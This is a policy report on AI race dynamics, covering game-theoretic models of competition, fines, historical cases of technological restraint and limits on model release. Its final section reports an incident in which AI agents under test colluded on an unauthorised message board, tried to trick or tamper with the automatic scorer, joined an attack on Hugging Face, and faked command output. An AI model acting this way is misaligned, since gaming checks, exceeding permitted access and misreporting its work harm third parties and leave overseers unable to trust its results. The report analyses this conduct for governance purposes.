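New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the amount of the maximum fine about every 13 minutes.

In the invented example, the penalty has to exceed 22 per cent of the prize. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be imposed, would do that only if the prize were worth less than about $4.5 million. This comparison also overstates how much the act restrains speed, because hurrying is not in itself a violation.

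Revenue is an imperfect measure because OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to the same article. A company that loses money now in the hope of leading the market later presumably compares the fine with the value of that lead, which may be much greater than one quarter's sales.

OpenAI also faces legal risks beyond RAISE. California's suit against the company rests on broader laws, and people harmed by an AI system may be able to sue its maker. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of yearly world turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn, which could cost far more than any fine because the company would lose the sales that made speed worthwhile. So although one fine equals only 13 minutes of revenue, it doesn't follow that OpenAI can ignore the law. To judge the whole system, one would have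 to multiply each of these costs by its probability, add them up, and compare the total with the value of a few months' lead.

### Why norms and national rules give way

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's progress depends on its skill and on the risks it takes. The team that makes the most progress builds the AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety that team kept. The model has a variable called "enmity", which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At maximum enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

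More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks contributes more to progress than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that can see it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety might put it ahead. This suggests some caution about disclosure laws. Publishing exactly how far ahead a developer is might lead its rivals to cut safety, though publishing how it tests its models probably wouldn't.

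Abraham and colleagues object that the model leaves out the teams' incentives to invest. Because the model assumes a race, it can't show what would stop companies from entering one.

If competition makes carelessness profitable, the next question is who could penalize it heavily enough to deter it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, sort the candidates into subnational, national and international. Their subnational category covers professional bodies, companies and researchers who enforce norms on one another. It excludes American state laws, because courts can enforce them.

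Norms work through disapproval and lost reputation, and they sometimes succeed. Thousands of Google employees protested when the company joined a Pentagon programme that could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and Google let the project lapse. According to Emery-Xu et al., this kind of enforcement works only if people agree on its aims and the threat of disapproval outweighs the drive for profit or security. In the invented example, colleagues' disapproval would have to be worth more than 22. Emery-Xu et al. expect norms to fail where an invention would make its first owner extremely rich or shift the balance of power between states. They note that after ChatGPT's success Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and that Microsoft and Google dismissed members of their AI ethics teams as competition intensified. These episodes fit the argument, but there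 are only a few of them, and companies dismiss staff for many reasons.

The White House accord relies on much the same mechanism, because it has no legal penalty. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, its signatories will keep to it while doing so puts them at little disadvantage. The accord will face its real test when one of them could take a large lead by cutting an evaluation short.

Unlike norms, national laws carry penalties, and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider them a promising way to govern how people deploy AI. They are less hopeful about development, because a state may gain by letting its own companies cut corners. They compare restricting only one's own country to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. National standards are also hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments. Developers can be expected to object to rules that don't bind their competitors.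 The French developer Mistral, for example, lobbied European regulators to relax rules on general-purpose AI, arguing that they could stop European firms from catching up.

National rules may drive some development abroad, but they can still constrain foreign developers. These developers usually want customers in large markets, and a state can set conditions for access to its market. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even countries with weak technology industries can impose billion-dollar fines on multinationals such as Google. National rules will therefore have the most force against developers that need the country's customers, and much less against a foreign military laboratory or a company that publishes its model for anyone to download.

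### When rivals meet repeatedly

The analysis so far assumes that each developer chooses only once, but real developers choose again with every new AI system. The threat of a later race may therefore restrain them even without government intervention, as in the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, works out when it would. The paper treats long working hours and the AI race as instances of one problem, a "structural tragedy", and gives five conditions for diagnosing it:

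1. several independent actors make their own decisions;
2. each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others;
3. seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do;
4. everyone would nevertheless be better off if all showed restraint;
5. structural barriers, such as the lack of a common authority or of reliable monitoring, make an agreement hard to enforce.

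Conditions 3 and 4 extend the prisoner's dilemma to any number of actors, and the invented example meets both. Condition 5 separates problems that institutions have solved from those that persist. Ice hockey players once gained a slight edge by playing without helmets, though everyone was safer with them, and a league-wide rule removed the problem. The league had a clear authority, and anyone could see who was wearing a helmet. AI developers have no common authority across borders, and outsiders can't easily see how carefully a company tests its models.

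Dasdan then considers a simple arrangement for repeated play, in which everyone shows restraint until someone detects a breach, and after that nobody does. Let *G* be the one-time gain from breaking the arrangement, *v* the benefit per round of mutual restraint over mutual racing, *ψ* the chance that others detect a breach, and *δ* the weight an actor gives to the next round relative to the present one, from 0 to just under 1. The arrangement can sustain itself if, for every actor,

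(1 − *δ*) × *G* ≤ *δ* × *ψ* × *v*.

In the invented example, *G* is 70 − 48 = 22 and *v* is 48 − 30 = 18. If rivals detect every breach, the developers need a *δ* of at least 0.55 to hold back, which means valuing the next round slightly more than half as much as this one. If rivals detect half of all breaches, the minimum rises to about 0.71. If they detect one in ten, it is about 0.92. Secrecy therefore makes an agreement harder to sustain, as impatience does, and better monitoring can sustain one without higher fines.

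This arithmetic assumes that the game goes on indefinitely, but Abraham and colleagues doubt that an AI race would. They study two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. They assume that AGI arrives once and ends the game. Suppose that speeding up would bring a country a net gain of 10 if AGI arrived in the current round, while care brings 5 more than speed in every round in which AGI doesn't arrive. If both countries stick to one pace until AGI arrives, their model implies that mutual care is stable only while the chance of arrival in a given round is below one third. As AGI gets closer, the expected future rewards for restraint shrink and the expected gain from speed grows. An agreement that has held for years could therefore fail in the last few months before AGI,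 when the systems are most dangerous.

The mathematics is more certain than how well the five conditions describe AI. Dasdan checked the formal results by computer, but acknowledges that the paper argues for conditions 3 and 4 informally in the case of AI and doesn't derive them. The paper's "Tragedy Index" scores AI governance at 3,981, and climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs at 1,000 each. Those scores come from one person's ratings on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, so the ranking is best read as Dasdan's view.

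Dasdan predicts that voluntary pauses will either not happen or collapse quickly, and that companies' safety commitments will erode as capabilities advance. A verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers would count against the paper's analysis. So would evidence that a company earned more by holding back alone than it would have by racing.

### What 272 experts expected

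Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

"Competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity. Only dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks scored as high. The experts estimated, on average, a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", their estimate fell to 7 per cent. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks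 also fell by about nine or ten points, but they started higher and both ended at 12 per cent.

The drop from 16.6 to 7 per cent suggests that these experts did not consider the race unstoppable, but it gives little evidence about which rules would slow it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so each expert may have imagined a different package, and the survey didn't ask which measures would work. It is also unclear from the study whether experts thought competition was easy to reduce or whether its figure simply had more room to fall.

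The percentages need careful interpretation. The study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, and the financial threshold is much lower than the one used in this report. The experts rated only the risks they knew well, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

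The experts in the study gave most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition can weaken both groups together, because developers who fall behind by being careful are tempted to press governments for weaker rules. The penalty was fixed in the invented example, but in practice the companies that would pay it can try to change it.

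### When the race is a stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model. In another standard game, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit if not. If competition works this way, restraint is stable once the two sides trust each other, because neither gains by breaking an agreement the other keeps.

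Abraham and colleagues give an exact condition for when a race between two countries changes from one game to the other. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a careful country still beats a fast one, and *c* the harm that both suffer if either speeds up. Two countries moving at the same speed each have an even chance of winning, so speeding up against a careful rival raises a country's expected payoff, before subtracting the harm, by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, mutual care and mutual racing are both stable. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.25, the threshold for *c* is 20.

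In this model, unlike the invented example, the full harm applies as soon as one country speeds up. The example would become a stag hunt if the chance of disaster were 20 per cent whenever either developer was fast, and if each developer lost 200 in a disaster instead of 100. The first change alone isn't enough, because a lone fast developer would still expect 60, more than the 48 from mutual care. With both changes, two careful developers expect 46 each, a lone fast developer expects 40 and its careful rival −20, and two fast developers expect 10 each. Each developer then does best by matching the other's choice.

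Each developer's choice now depends on how confident it is that the other will be careful. Being careful is the better choice for A only if A thinks there is at least an 83 per cent chance that B will be careful too. An expected penalty of 12 for going fast lowers the required confidence to 50 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of that size had no effect. Modest fines and credible inspections are therefore much more useful if the race is a stag hunt.

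*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who takes the danger seriously should prefer a mutual pause to building superintelligence alone. The essay assigns a value of zero to a world where nobody builds it. If winning has value *W*, and doom has value −*D* and probability *q*, building alone has an expected value of (1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D*. This is negative when *q* exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore prefer a mutual pause if the chance of doom is above 10 per cent. If they think doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more.

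The argument depends heavily on how much leaders value winning. A commenter on the essay notes that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might think a fast victory would decide whether they die or live more or less indefinitely. For that person *W* is enormous, which raises the threshold.

Other researchers also find room for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a race between states to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating shared risks to a model of such a race, and these risks could create conditions for cooperation. All these results depend on the players themselves, not just outside experts, recognising the shared danger.

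### More players and mistaken beliefs

Restraint usually gets harder as the number of actors grows. When many actors share the harm from one actor's haste, that actor bears less of the damage it causes, while its private gain may stay the same. Dasdan's condition for repeated play must also hold for every participant, so a single developer that is short of money and needs a success this year can make the whole arrangement fail. It helps that few companies can build frontier models. Dasdan's count of actors is large partly because it includes states and the businesses that deploy AI, and a rule covering only the largest training runs could apply to a much smaller group.

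An overconfident competitor may not even want an agreement. Suppose A believes it would win 80 of the prize in an open race because its researchers are better. It then expects a payoff of 80 − 20 = 60 when both are fast, more than the 48 it would get from mutual care, so it will reject an agreement that seems to leave everyone better off. B may believe the same about itself, and they can't both be right. Dasdan offers three replies to a confident leader: a disaster would strike the winner too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and rivals can copy, steal or rediscover a lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly leads can erode in early 2025, when it released a reasoning model that performed well and smaller versions that anyone could download. These replies may persuade a cautious board, but they have less effect on an executive who thinks the company can control whatever it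 builds.

Developers can also misjudge each other. In a stag hunt, this may lead two companies to race even though both would prefer to slow down. What people in the industry say doesn't reveal whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". People would say this in either game, since in both everyone prefers slowing together to racing and nobody wants to slow alone.

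Axios also reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a company may stop without an agreement when its own systems pose an obvious danger. A more informative case would be a leading developer slowing down in a way its competitors could verify. If those competitors then sped up to take its customers, the race would look like a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule would need penalties larger than the gain from speed. If they slowed down too, inspections and a modest fine might be enough.

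## Learning from technologies that were restrained

Models of a race depend on payoffs that nobody can measure for AI. History offers another kind of evidence, because states and companies have sometimes chosen not to build a powerful technology, or have built it and then given it up. But it is easy to credit a rule with stopping a technology that was too expensive or that hardly anyone wanted.

### Five questions to ask of a case

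1. Who wanted the technology, and what did they expect to gain from it?
2. How scarce were the materials, equipment and skills needed to make it?
3. What exactly did the rules forbid, and whom did they bind?
4. Could outsiders see a breach?
5. Which factor did most of the work?

The last question is the hardest. The best way to answer it is to compare two situations that differ in one important respect, such as two countries under the same treaty or two uses of the same technique. Without such a comparison, people tend to credit whichever factor suits their argument.

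*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many cases of delay and restraint, and a few of them show how uncertain the causes can be. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also attributes the early decline of the electric car to the masculine image of petrol cars and the appeal of touring. But early batteries gave cars a short range, and if that was the main reason, the case offers little evidence about whether culture can restrain a technology.

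*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, discusses precedents for each of its articles but warns in its commentary that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure, not that the measure will work.

### Why so few states built the bomb

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Three years later President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine countries have the bomb, according to Asterisk, and about two dozen keep some capacity to build one.

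Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 16 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. (Another summary of the same study gives 17 launches.) So 21 countries considered the bomb and never got it, and 15 of those stopped before launching a programme. This suggests that motives mattered more than technical failure, but it doesn't prove it, since a government may decide not to start because controls would make the project slow and expensive.

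Controls on material and equipment focus on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that producing this material is the hardest step in building a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first, and France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries listed items that buyers could have only under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and began to coordinate their sales. The treaty's membership grew from 46 to 91 countries by 1975.

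These controls had gaps. Under a basic agreement with the IAEA, a country itself declares which sites inspectors may see. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme.

Several things reduced countries' desire for a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without one, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Kemp told MIT News that most states without a serious security threat probably value their economic and political ties more than a weapon that would damage them. Norms also helped. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. As in the stag hunt, each country needs confidence that the others will cooperate. A country that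 joins such a treaty gives its neighbours that confidence, so they have less reason to start programmes of their own.

Pressure is harder to assess. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Sanctions probably deterred some states that never risked them, but their record against determined governments is mixed. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, analysed data on countries from 1945 to 2012 and found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage a weapons programme than to reverse one. The signal that a policy sent about the target's security mattered most. In Sytsma's framework, a threat raises the cost of the bomb, *C*, but it can also raise its value, *V*, to a government that now feels less safe.

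### What scholars still dispute

Kemp argues that during the 1970s and 1980s, controls lost the power to stop a capable state. The argument rests partly on interviews with technical directors of centrifuge programmes in nearly a dozen countries. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently but never built a weapon, so something other than a lack of equipment must have stopped them.

Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, by contrast, said at a Carnegie Endowment event that nuclear weapons programmes are rarely home-grown, and stressed the help that came from other states, companies and illicit networks (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). *Spreading Temptation*, a study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, finds that even help as innocent as training scientists makes a country more likely to seek the bomb and eventually to get it.

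This dispute is partly about what the evidence can show. A country that accepted foreign help may have been able to manage without it, only more slowly, and a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements. Scott Sagan's review *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* concluded that scholars still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power relates to weapons.

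*Spreading Temptation* argues that having a capability can create the wish to use it. If this is right, supply and demand are less separate than the two strategies in this report suggest. Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* includes domestic politics as well as security among its explanations for demand. A nuclear establishment with staff and a budget can become a lobby for the bomb.

On balance, motives seem to explain why most states have not built nuclear weapons, while controls delayed the few that were determined to build them. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a quotation from a Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

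### Pakistan got through the controls

Pakistan did face a threat from India, a much larger neighbour with which it had fought several wars, and India's 1974 test made the danger nuclear. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan for much of the 1970s, had talked of eating "grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb. The engineer A.Q. Khan, who had worked for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which bought parts through a network of foreign suppliers. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998.

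Centrifuge technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A control that fails once can therefore create a new supplier who ignores it. Libya bought the equipment but never built a bomb. Kemp attributes this to its political and bureaucratic institutions, which could not run a demanding research programme.

Nonproliferation also did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and the two countries still had about 57,000 aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Keeping the number of nuclear powers down to nine is an encouraging precedent for AI if the main danger comes from terrorists or small states. But if the main danger is the leading developers racing each other, the closer parallel is the arms race, which the treaty didn't stop.

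### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials were willing to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how their proposal changed before it reached the United Nations. In March, State Department consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. It would spread these facilities among countries so that none would fall far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

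Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan in June, made it harsher. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until much later and could withdraw without losing much. The Soviet counterproposal required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, kept the veto and left countries to punish violations under their own laws.

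A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", because several causes contributed to it. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, their mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Neither paused its weapons programme during the talks. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, later wrote that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb and understood that Truman would not give up the American ones. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

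Judged by the five questions, the plan would have given an international body complete control of the scarce input, but it would at first have done nothing about each side's reasons for wanting the bomb. The treaty of 1968 was less ambitious. One of the studies that Hatz reviews argues that it became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The study also argues that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

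### Cloning, biological weapons and spinning machines

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned reproductive cloning (creating a child who is a genetic copy of someone else), and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nobody has since produced convincing evidence of a cloned child. The materials needed are not especially rare, since fertility clinics already handle eggs and embryos. But few people want a cloned child, would-be parents have safer options, and a country that went first would gain neither wealth nor military power.

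Research cloning uses the same technique as cloning a child, but to make embryos for medical research, and countries restrained it much less. Britain allowed it, UN members split over it in a vote, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon used it to produce human stem cells. Both kinds of cloning caused similar moral unease, but research cloning promised medical benefits. Weak demand is therefore the most likely reason that the bans on cloning children have held.

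Biological weapons show what can happen when a government still wants a weapon that a treaty forbids. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union joined but secretly continued its programme. The treaty has no formal inspection process, and defectors exposed the breach, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so the ban mostly confirmed its existing policy. The ban had much less effect on the Soviet Union, which still wanted the weapons.

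A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and companies object to inspectors who might learn their trade secrets. The United States rejected one proposed verification method partly for that reason. When nobody can check, a lack of reported breaches is weak evidence of compliance.

Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home failed more openly. It banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, yet *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that from the 1780s to the 1840s people regularly smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers left illegally. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789 and helped found its textile industry. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and Parliament repealed it.

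Foreign manufacturers had a great deal to gain from the knowledge, and one person could memorize it and take it abroad. Only Britain imposed the ban, which protected its commercial lead, so no other country had any reason to help enforce it.

### What AI has in common with these cases

| | Nuclear weapons | Cloned children | Biological weapons | British machinery | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
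| Who wanted it | A few threatened or ambitious states | Very few people | Some states, including the Soviet Union | Manufacturers and governments abroad | Companies and states, for profit and power |
| Scarce inputs | Fissile material | None very scarce | Specialist skills | Skilled workers, for a time | Advanced chips; copies of a finished model are cheap |
| What rules forbade | Acquiring weapons, for most states | Creating a cloned child | Developing and stockpiling weapons | Exporting machines; emigration of skilled workers | Little so far; mostly secrecy about risks |
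| Could outsiders see a breach? | Often, but late | Probably, after a birth | Rarely | Often, but too late | Large data centres, yes; what runs inside, hardly |
| Result | Nine nuclear states | No confirmed case | Major secret breach | Technology spread | Undecided |
| Main factor | Weak demand in most states, with controls causing delay | Weak demand | Strong demand in Moscow and no inspections | Strong demand and portable knowledge | – |

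Demand for AI most resembles the demand for British machinery. AI is also hard to inspect from outside, like a biological weapons programme. It most clearly resembles nuclear weapons in depending on a scarce physical input, though the comparison between chips and uranium has limits.

Other differences from nuclear weapons make AI harder to restrain. A country can run nuclear power stations without taking the steps unique to making bombs. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that no similar line separates helpful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra warheads give a state little benefit once it can retaliate after any attack, but they see no such plateau in the strategic value of AI. The norm against nuclear weapons grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI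 has caused no comparable disaster.

Maas identifies features that helped countries or companies hold back on their own: a long development period without a profitable product, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI clearly lacks the first two, because companies sell each new model as they go and several of them compete.

One difference between AI and nuclear weapons may favour restraint. An AI system could pursue goals of its own, which governments did not expect of a bomb, so leaders who fear losing control of such a system may want it less than Pakistan wanted a bomb.

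### Are these cases a biased sample?

A list of restrained technologies leaves out those that spread, and may consist mostly of things that nobody wanted very much. Cloned children fit that description, as do some of Maas's other examples, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, which cost too much and carried obvious risks.

Maas argues that people tend to overlook successful restraint because they remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed more than the weapons that were never built. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas has a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but many still need analysis, so we can't tell from the list how often restraint succeeds when demand is strong.

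Forecasts help with this problem because forecasters choose the cases before they know the results. The secret study behind Kennedy's 1963 warning named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device a year later, and South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. The other four, half the list, never built any. Because officials chose these states expecting proliferation, this is much better evidence than a collection of successes chosen afterwards, though it covers only eight countries and one technology.

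Choosing cases more carefully doesn't answer the objection about the size of the gains. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI able to replace most human labour could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Few technologies have had similar potential, and they consider the machines of the Industrial Revolution among the closest parallels. Because the British bans failed, they think regulation is unlikely to prevent such growth, although it may delay it.

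Their conclusion is about stopping an economic transformation for decades. Preventing a catastrophe may require less, such as not building particular systems until someone can control them. The British case most resembles an export control that one country imposes to protect its own lead, and it is a discouraging precedent for such controls. It doesn't test an agreement among rivals who all fear the same disaster, because foreign mill owners had no fear of spinning machines.

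## Limiting which systems are released or used

An AI developer can sell a model's answers while keeping the model on its own servers, just as Britain could sell cloth abroad without sending the machines that made it. As long as nobody steals the model, this makes it possible to limit who can use a dangerous ability and when.

### From a test to a decision

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a basic process in which a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer stops training and deploying it, investigates, adds safeguards, and resumes only when the model meets a safety standard.

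To test for a dangerous capability, examiners give the model tasks that resemble parts of a real attack. Success shows that the capability exists, but failure is weaker evidence, because better instructions or tools might have brought the capability out. Tests can also become too easy to be informative. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Either the developer or an outside organisation can run the tests. Alaga and Schuett add that even if the developer runs them, an outsider could write them, which would at least stop the company from choosing easy ones.

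Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the benefit lost by holding back a safe one. Let *H* be that harm, *C* that lost benefit, and *p* the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. Holding the model back is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be 19 times the lost benefit, the threshold is 5 per cent. But a company may bear the full loss from a delay and only a small part of the harm. If it counts a tenth of the harm, its threshold rises to about 34 per cent. The company and a regulator could then agree on the test results and still disagree about whether to release any model with a risk between 5 and 34 per cent. Regulators can also be too cautious, because the public blames them more readily for disasters than for lost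 benefits.

Once a model crosses the threshold, there are four main options, and a government or company can combine them.

| Option | What it does | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Bans release without permission | Test results and safeguards that an outsider can check | A regulator, if a law gives it the power |
| Restrict access | Gives the model, or its riskiest abilities, only to vetted users | Who needs the ability, who is trustworthy, and whether the safeguards withstand attack | Usually the developer |
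| Delay | Moves the release to a later date | What protective work will happen meanwhile, and how to tell that it is finished | Usually the developer |
| Withhold | Keeps the model from all outside users | A danger that no available safeguard reduces enough, and proof that the company can contain the model | Usually the developer |

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays off the market while its safety is uncertain. If a regulator instead has the power to withdraw models, as the European Commission does, a model stays on the market until an official has a case against it.

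OpenAI went through most of this sequence with its Astra model. In August 2026 it slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it announced that the model had reached that level. It would still release Astra broadly soon, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

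So a voluntary threshold did change what OpenAI released, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI had written the threshold, judged the evidence and chosen the remedy. It was also rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were mostly hypothetical, so there were good reasons to update it. Still, anyone relying on such a framework should compare the old and new versions, because a threshold doesn't limit releases if the company raises it just as a model reaches it.

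Anthropic, meanwhile, said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Both companies take part in a federal review, but it is voluntary and the government has not published the details. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that the length of a delay matters less than whether laboratories have "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. That is a sensible test for any delay, because a company that announces a date without naming the work it will finish by then has only postponed the risk.

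### Fewer people who can misuse a model

Release limits work best against misuse. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt mass harm. A model with ten million users would reach about ten such people, while one with a thousand vetted users would probably reach none. The developer can also watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and improve its filters after a mistake.

A restricted release can help defenders too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That figure comes from Anthropic, which made the decision to restrict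 access, and finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it. But a general release would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders.

Staged releases can be very short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone else 13 days later. That may be enough time to find an obvious fault, but hardly enough to repair much of the world's software.

One company's limits on use can fail in the same way as a lone decision not to release a system, because the customer can find another supplier. When Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI made the deal even though it says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

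### An attack that began in a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents came to attack Hugging Face. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model.

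Limits on release could not have prevented this attack, because it began in the kind of test run before a release decision. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A rule to prevent a repeat would therefore have to cover training and testing. It could require proper isolation, live monitoring and a person with the authority to stop a test.

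The incident also weakens the evidence used in release decisions. Agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators analysed. The fakes the investigators found were easy to notice and only rarely seemed intended to deceive people. But an examiner who relies on a log has to be sure that the system being tested cannot alter that log.

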